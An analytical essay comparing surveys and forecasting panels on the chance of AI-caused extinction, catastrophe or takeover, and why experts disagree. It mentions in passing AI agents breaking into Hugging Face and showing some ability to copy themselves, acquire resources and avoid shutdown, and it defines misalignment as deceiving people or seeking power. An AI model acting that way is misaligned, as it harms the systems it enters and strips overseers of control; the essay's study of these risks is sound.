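### How the physicists and futurists compare

Lawrence Krauss calculated that a computer would match the brain's efficiency in about 2135, which is later than the dates AI researchers chose for either tasks or occupations. Michio Kaku expects dangerous robots near the end of the century, close to the researchers' date for occupations. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is earlier than both of theirs, but it isn't eccentric, since the 2023 respondents together gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

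Aguirre claimed in March 2025 that few experts still thought AGI was decades away. In an AI Impacts survey that closed three months earlier, researchers gave only a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within about 18 years. HLMI is a demanding standard, so some of them may have expected AGI sooner. But the survey doesn't show anything like the agreement he described.

Good and Hawking expected machines to improve themselves at an explosive rate. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that the argument for this was broadly correct. 29% gave it more than a 60% chance, and half gave it 40% or less. Researchers might answer differently now that they have seen AI systems write much of the code for their successors.

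Hinton is more pessimistic than the typical respondent, even though his figure of 10% equals the latest median. In September 2026 he gave that figure for AI killing everyone within ten years, whereas the researchers' estimates had no deadline and included futures in which people survive but are disempowered. Hinton also had alarming evidence that the researchers lacked, because they answered in December 2024, well before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

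Yudkowsky and Soares are near the high extreme, since at least 95% of the 2023 respondents put the risk at 70% or lower. At least 5% answered 0%, which would fit Penrose's view. The range is so wide that nearly anyone quoted in a newspaper can find some AI researchers who agree. But it is wrong to say either that no serious researcher worries about extinction or that the field agrees the danger is great.

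### Who answers, and who doesn't

In early 2024, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to the 2023 survey from researchers, including two who had been invited to take part but did not. Grace responded to some of the objections in the article, and in October 2025 she published a longer defence, AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

People who fear AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. If 15% of those invited reply and half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, AI Impacts knows of only 7 or 8 people in every 100 invited who hold that opinion. The published median describes the whole field only if those who didn't reply think much like those who did.

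Grace argues that a 15% response rate is normal or even high for such a large survey. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. This answers the complaint that AI Impacts did a poor job, but the results are still uncertain because a survey with a normal response rate can still miss people with different opinions.

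The survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so the extinction questions couldn't have been why most people decided to take part. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end.

Grace also worked out a worst case, in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people and another 5% of the least worried skipped the question. The true median would then be the answer at the 45th percentile of the responses, which was still 5% in 2023. The 10% median from 2024 is less robust. If the least worried 5% were also missing from that survey, the true share giving at least 10% would be about 48%, and the median would fall below 10%.

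AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who chose "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the risk was also 5%. This is the strongest evidence that committed worriers did not produce the headline number, even if they were more likely to reply.

AI Impacts also compared groups that replied at different rates. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who did their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but gave higher estimates of the risk and earlier dates for HLMI. Underrepresenting them would make the field look slightly less worried than it is.

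Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she generally doesn't respond to strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that busy senior people were less likely to reply than junior ones. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Including them would probably bring in more people who study discrimination and privacy, though it's hard to say how they would answer questions about extinction.

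The pool of researchers that surveys draw on may itself be skewed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, warns that these surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, which would make their predicted dates too early. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

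Some people at those companies are much more worried than the median respondent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes twelve interviews that Palisade Research published with current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

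An audience at Harvard shows how much difference that kind of selection can make. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend a public event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the general question before the event began. That is three times the figure for AI researchers, though part of the gap may come from the altered wording and the two years between the surveys. Compared with that audience, AI Impacts' respondents look like a fairly ordinary group of researchers.

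### Prompting, funding and guesswork

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and declined to answer. He told Scientific American that many of them took the point of view of people who already believe in the danger, and that some required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it. He complained that AI Impacts asked about extinction without describing how it would happen or what the machines could do.

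Dietterich's point about assuming HLMI applies to the question about five long-run outcomes. An answer of 5% to that question means 5% if such machines arrive, so someone who thinks they probably never will should give a lower overall risk. The point doesn't apply to the general question, which is about "future AI advances" and doesn't assume HLMI. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because adding a mechanism, as the version about control does, seems to raise people's estimates, and leaving it out means nobody knows what they had in mind.

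The critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both are connected with effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with its influence on the debate. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to paying respondents, and she points out that it would be strange to spend $100,000 reducing a bias she secretly wanted.

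Her reply makes deliberate manipulation unlikely. The funders' interests could still have influenced which questions seemed worth asking, and she accepts that criticism of her links to effective altruism is hard to avoid. The best protection is that anyone can read the questions and ask them again in a new survey. Zhang and colleagues' lower figure shows that a different survey may well get a different answer, though not one close to zero.

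Dietterich's most serious objection was that few respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Grace's own evidence supports him. To show that activists hadn't inflated the results, she noted that people who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. That is evidence against bias, but it also means that many answers are first impressions. Some people may say 5% when they only mean "very unlikely", and would struggle to explain why they hadn't said 0.1%.

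Grace largely accepts this. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and recommends investigating the danger rather than acting on the exact numbers. She still defends the surveys, partly because they disproved the common claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction. She also argues that governments have to decide how strictly to regulate AI, and every such decision depends on somebody's guess about the future. The guesses of a few thousand informed people are probably better than those of one minister, though less useful than the careful study of each risk that Dietterich wants.

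Grace and colleagues acknowledge that knowing how to build AI may not make someone good at forecasting it. In 2023, their respondents thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem of the kind that OpenAI claimed to have solved in 2026.

### When researchers name the risks themselves

In a survey published in 2025, Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London let more than 4,000 AI researchers describe their concerns in their own words, which avoided the problem of prompting. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio.

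The 3% and 51% figures can both be right because they measure different things. A researcher might be 90% sure that AI will make false information much worse and give extinction a 5% chance. If asked for her main concern, she might well write "misinformation". She would then be among the 97% who didn't name existential risk, even though her estimate for extinction would match the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

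AI Impacts' own results show the same priorities. In the December 2024 round, 83% of respondents rated the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figure was 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. That is far more than 3%, probably because people will agree that a danger on a list is worrying even if they would never have brought it up.

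The 3% figure is good evidence against the claim that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. It can't show how likely researchers think extinction is, because they weren't asked for a probability. A person's main worry also depends on how soon they expect the harm and whether they feel able to do anything about it.

The University College London survey also has weaknesses. AI Impacts notes that only 4% of those invited responded, and criticises the researchers for choosing whom to invite in a way that outsiders can't check. It adds that they seem to have excluded 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts removed a larger share of replies from its own 2024 round, about 23%, but it had a good reason, since it had invited those people by mistake.

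### Should development slow down?

Researchers who think the risk is real disagree about whether AI companies should slow down. In the December 2024 round, AI Impacts asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about the future. A faster pace was chosen by 34%, a slower pace by 34%, and the current pace by 29%. Support for a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed far more about AI safety research, and 72% wanted more of it.

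Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. We could conclude that support has grown from a third to a half only if both surveys used the same question and similar samples. Wanting a slower pace than today's is also a milder position than wanting development to stop.

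The news site Cybernews polled only 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Even if it had chosen them at random, a result of 50% could easily be wrong by ten points in either direction. A poll that small might detect a very large change in opinion since 2024, but not a moderate one.

Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave. In 18% of their explanations the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk thinks they are probably echoing what people have written, so it would be a mistake to count their answers as a second opinion. Someone who asks a chatbot how dangerous AI is may get a version of AI Impacts' own results that understates how much researchers disagree.

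## What do forecasting panels find?

AI Impacts' general question has no deadline and covers two different outcomes, so a researcher who answers 10% will never find out whether that was a good answer. People who run forecasting panels try to avoid this by defining each outcome precisely, setting a date, asking for written reasons, and scoring the forecasts once the date has passed.

The definitions in forecasting questions can be strict. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's newest models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the suspension did not count as such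 a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from what happened. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that took place gets (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and one who gave 50% gets 0.25. Lower scores are better, and forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Superforecasters are people who have scored unusually well on short-range questions, often about politics or economics. Most of them are not specialists in the subjects they forecast.

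Forecasts of extinction can be scored only if people survive, and even then the scores are little help in judging which forecaster was right. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who put the risk at 3% gets a squared-error score of 0.0009, where 0 is perfect, and one who put it at 0.38% gets about 0.00001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the first forecaster thought extinction about eight times as likely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, add that it is hard to find near-term events that would show who is right about the long run.

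### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Later in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament meant to address these problems. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. They worked first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's forecasts and reasoning. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded both accuracy and reasons that helped others forecast better. Because some forecasts could not be checked until 2100, some of the bonuses went to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say.

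In the tournament, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. This definition of extinction is slightly looser than RAND's, so an attack that left 4,000 survivors would count as extinction in the tournament but not under RAND's definition. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
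|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the gap between the two groups' forecasts, in percentage points, was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war. But both groups thought AI was several times as likely to cause a catastrophe as to cause extinction, which fits RAND's finding that the difficult part of causing extinction is killing the last survivors.

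Neither group expected an AI catastrophe soon. The experts put the chance at 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, while the superforecasters put it at 0.01% and 0.73%. Both groups finished forecasting a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most people had not yet used a modern chatbot.

People who were good at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower estimates of every risk. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether this skill is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. It may be, but people with common opinions also find it easier to guess what most others think. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so the early results do not show which group to believe.

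### Why months of debate changed so little

The plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce estimates that both groups could accept. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that this failed for most of the risks. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion changed neither group's views materially. Even the most active participants seldom changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading one another.

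Some of the reasons were practical. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants later recalled arguing in written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous users and often waiting more than a week for a reply. One participant had forgotten the details by the time replies came. Another suspected that experts overrate the dangers they study, that superforecasters underrate them, and that team loyalty made both groups more stubborn.

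Better conversations might have narrowed the gap, but probably would not have closed it. The people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 questions about the next few years, but drew different conclusions about the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried forecasters to study the disagreement more closely, as described in its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

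The experts were not a random sample of their professions. The institute found specialists hard to recruit, since few will spend months debating existential risk with strangers. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% median therefore describes the AI specialists who took part, and the median for AI specialists in general could be lower or higher.

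A separate survey also gives reason to doubt the percentages themselves. The institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of dying from lightning. The second figure is 750,000 times smaller than the first.

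One of the institute's staff, speaking for himself, thought this had affected the tournament less, because many of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but nobody had tested how much smaller the effect was. If the format changed the experts' answers by even a factor of ten, their 3% could have been 0.3%, close to the superforecasters' estimate.

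### A slow future and a rapid one

The institute now runs a larger panel that deals only with AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. They answer a new set of questions, called a wave, every month or two. Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and closed a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

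In this wave the institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe in two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The institute again defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people.

If progress is slow, the median expert gave a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten people into taking precautions, as Carlsmith expects early failures to do.

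These forecasts are far below Hinton's 10% estimate that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Even assuming rapid progress, the median LEAP expert put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity within about 25 years at 5%. The experts may have raised their estimates since then because of the break-ins, but those estimates would have to be far higher to match Hinton's.

To turn the two forecasts for 2100 into one, a reader has to decide how likely each future is. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the chance of slow progress is 70% and the chance of rapid progress is 30%:

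0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 1.4% + 3% = 4.4%

Moving ten percentage points of probability from the slow future to the rapid one adds 0.8 points to the total, so even odds would give 6%. Any weighting gives a total between 2% and 10%. The calculation leaves out the futures in between, and it combines medians that may come from different people. An expert who thinks rapid progress is likely may also think it is unusually dangerous, so the panel's overall median could differ from 4.4%.

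The experts also attributed a larger share of the risk to AI if progress is rapid. In that future, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow future, AI's share was roughly 30%. Some who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. By that reasoning, a nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning system might count towards AI's share, even though people would have fired the missiles.

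### What the 23% meant

For LEAP's first results, from November 2025, experts estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress), at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute described these figures as the chances of each scenario, which the experts had not been asked to estimate.

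A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panellist is certain that the panel will split evenly over whether progress was rapid. She answers 50%. Another thinks there is an even chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that everyone says so, and an even chance that nobody does. His best answer is also 50%, although he is sure that the panel will be unanimous.

Even a panellist who understood the question could seem to think rapid progress more likely than he did. Suppose he gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, he thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid". If it doesn't, he thinks 15% still will, because the descriptions leave room for argument. He should then expect 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%), and anyone who reads that as his probability of rapid progress will overstate it by half.

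Two outside critics pointed out the problem, and the institute agreed. By early December 2025 it had changed the wording to say that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario. It had also agreed to make clear that panellists chose the closest of three descriptions, because a future can fit one description best without matching every detail.

The odd question was useful because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the institute can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. However, some panellists probably gave their own probability of each scenario instead of forecasting the votes, as at least one superforecaster said he had. Correcting the report could not show how many others did the same, so the 23% cannot safely be read as either a forecast of the votes or the panellists' own probability.

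This was one question out of 18, and the critic who explained the error most fully did not think it discredited the others. It doesn't undermine the catastrophe forecasts in Wave 9, since panellists gave those directly as probabilities. But those forecasts depend on how each panellist imagines slow and rapid progress. One critic thought the original slow scenario was already close to AGI, while some of the people the institute heard from thought it had already come true.

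### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

In Wave 9 of LEAP, the institute asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. The superforecasters gave the highest figure, so their low estimates of extinction don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

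A single airliner crash caused by faulty AI software could count as such an event. Both groups thought that if one happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 31% chance of one in the next nine years. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

None of these figures measures the chance of an AI takeover, because they cover deaths and damage, not who holds power. A takeover that left everyone alive would not count as a catastrophe in either the tournament or LEAP, but a terrorist attack that killed a billion people with the help of an obedient AI system could. The chance of a takeover could also be lower than these figures, because some of the deaths they cover would not require one.

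The Wave 9 question closest to asking who holds power was about human governments. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Those who thought this more likely expected AI to improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. People would still be using those tools on other people, so this too falls short of an AI takeover.

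### MIT's study of 24 risks

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's FutureTech group led a broader study at the end of 2025 using the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed during the Cold War. Experts answer anonymously in several rounds, and between rounds they can revise their answers after seeing how others answered and why. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 272 experts from 37 countries took part and 214 completed all three rounds.

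The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to civilisation that is hard to measure, such as the global collapse of democracy.

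If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Dangerous AI capabilities came highest at 21.5%, closely followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. When the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions, five risks stayed above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm, at 12% each
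- inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power, at 11% each

All 24 stayed at 5% or more. The fall shows that the experts believed precautions would help. But Saeri and colleagues described those precautions only briefly, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing of AI companies and another a few voluntary tests.

The 10% figures sound far more alarming than LEAP's, mainly because their threshold is much lower. A million deaths is less than 1/800 of the toll that LEAP requires. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of annual world output, and it can come from harms that kill nobody. LEAP uses the same sum for its smaller harm event, so a cyberattack that counts as a catastrophe in the other study could fall well short of one in LEAP.

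Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the harms already cost more than that each year. A few of the experts still doubted that money was a good measure. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes one who called the question "severely flawed". This expert pointed out that if 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year each lost a year's work to AI, the damage would already exceed $1 million, even if everyone else was better off. By the same arithmetic, it would take two million such workers to reach $100 billion. That would be a painful recession in some professions, but few people would consider it as bad as a million deaths.

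Adding the risks together is also a mistake. If 18 independent dangers each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring that a catastrophe is likely, because they did not ask for the combined chance and the dangers are probably connected. The dangers also overlap, since an attack with a biological weapon made using AI could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

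The averages are means, so a few very high answers can raise them. Many participants volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through a colleague's nomination, 163 took part. Experts rated only the subjects they claimed to know, so some results come from small groups. For example, only 34 people listed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%.

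Misalignment is the category closest to takeover. It covers AI systems that act against the goals of their designers or users, possibly by deceiving people or seeking power. The experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe without new precautions and 9% with them. A bloodless takeover would probably count as a catastrophe in this study, because the scale includes the worldwide loss of human rights. But a misaligned trading program that lost $100 billion would also count, even if its owners switched it off the same day. Misalignment was also among the risks whose chance of catastrophe the experts disagreed about most, since there have been no past cases to guide them.

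## Does an expert's background shape the answer?

With no past takeovers to learn from, experts may fall back on the habits of their own profession. A physicist, an intelligence officer and an engineer could then draw different conclusions from the same evidence. But people with the same training also disagree. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

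They are extreme cases, but more typical AI researchers also disagree widely. According to the commentator Hanania, a quarter of the researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 round put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. A difference between professions would have to be very large to matter more than this disagreement among AI researchers.

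Researchers have measured some effects of background, mostly among people who work on AI. Ideas about how physicists, defence analysts and futurists think are still conjecture, because neither Field's survey nor the AI Impacts surveys compared the three groups.

### Knowing the arguments

Severin Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Field asked everyone how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

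The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent". People in the first tended to think that future AI systems would be tools without their own goals, that the catastrophic risks were overstated, and that humans could always switch a system off. People in the second expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

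These are tendencies, and many people don't fit neatly into either. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Only 21% of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, although much of the argument that AI could take over depends on it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The contrast was clearer for "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

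Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That may be true, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the danger. A student with friends in an AI safety group might pick up the vocabulary and the worry together. Similarly, people who know what a "rising sign" is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but that doesn't mean doubters need to study it. AI safety has experiments behind it, unlike astrology, but a vocabulary test can't show whether its arguments are right.

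The safety researchers alone could produce such a link. Suppose a survey of 100 people includes 10 safety researchers, who all know a term and all reject the claim that the risks are overstated. Of the other 90 people, 20 know the term and 70 don't, and half of each group accept the claim. Then 10 of the 30 people who know the term accept the claim (33%), compared with 50% of those who don't know it. The survey would show a gap of 17 points even though knowing the term makes no difference among the other 90 people.

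The safety researchers in Field's survey did answer differently from the other groups. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57 on the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But all nine of the safety researchers' averages are whole numbers divided by seven, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions.

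Field also tried an experiment that could help to separate cause from effect. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI
- part of Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies
- a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a *WIRED* article about misuse of AI that mentions neither AGI nor extinction, for comparison

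Concern rose slightly after participants read the texts, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

### An evening at Harvard

A longer session did change some people's answers. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

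About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their mean estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

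This suggests that hearing the arguments can cause concern, at least for a few minutes. But Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Forty others answered the first survey but not the second, and they may have been less impressed. Soares was also measuring the effect of a talk he gave about his own book.

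Before the event, people who knew the subject well gave much the same estimates as people who didn't, which differs from what Field found. Who chose to attend may explain the difference. People who know little about AI risk and aren't worried about it are unlikely to attend a talk with that title. If they stayed away, familiarity and concern could be linked in the general population even though the audience's estimates didn't show it.

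Academics and non-academics gave similar answers too, but only 25 of the 89 were academics. Over an hour, the newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. The newcomers' increase seems large for such a short time.

### Who ends up in the room

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related work. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median for AI researchers in general was 10%.

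People choose to work on AI safety because they already consider the danger serious, and those who decide it is negligible usually work on something else. Concern among AI safety researchers therefore doesn't by itself show that studying the danger closely reveals it to be greater than others realise.

Suppose 1,000 students look into AI risk. Half conclude that it is 2% and half that it is 30%, so their average estimate is 16%. One in ten of the first group and one in two of the second then take jobs in AI safety. The field gains 50 people who say 2% and 250 who say 30%, and their average is about 25%. That average is higher only because the students who thought the risk was greater were more likely to join the field, not because they knew anything the others didn't.

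The summit's organisers also filtered the participants by deciding whom to invite. One critic complained that they had favoured people with a particular outlook, and an organiser accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk.

Even in this group the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Some of that range came from the question, which didn't mention AI and combined two outcomes. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

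### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters

Karger and colleagues found a gap between superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, followed up on that gap and is the most detailed study of why informed people disagree. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 11 people from each side of the argument.

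The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of its members. The two groups differed in background as well as opinion, but because the organisers chose people for their opinions, the study can't show that one caused the other.

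Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with somebody from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views and look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that for a million years kept humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, so disempowerment alone did not count.

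Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said this was because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so much of the change was not due to the sceptics. But collaborations between opponents often end without one side clearly persuading the other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars asked about their work with an opponent, about 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

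Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. The two groups also didn't disagree mainly about the next few years. The question they found whose answer would do most to narrow the gap between them was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the outside world. In the break-ins of July 2026, AI agents showed only some of these abilities. Learning the answer in 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. If the answer was yes, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold, but only to 1%.

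Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the worried group's was 88%, so they largely agreed on the first step of the argument that AI could take over. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

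The sceptics gave several reasons for that long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as self-driving cars have shown, and robots might improve more slowly than software. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave about a 20% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 but be little used, compared with 4% for the worried group.

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of disasters. The table gives their median estimates for at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in human well-being.

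| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

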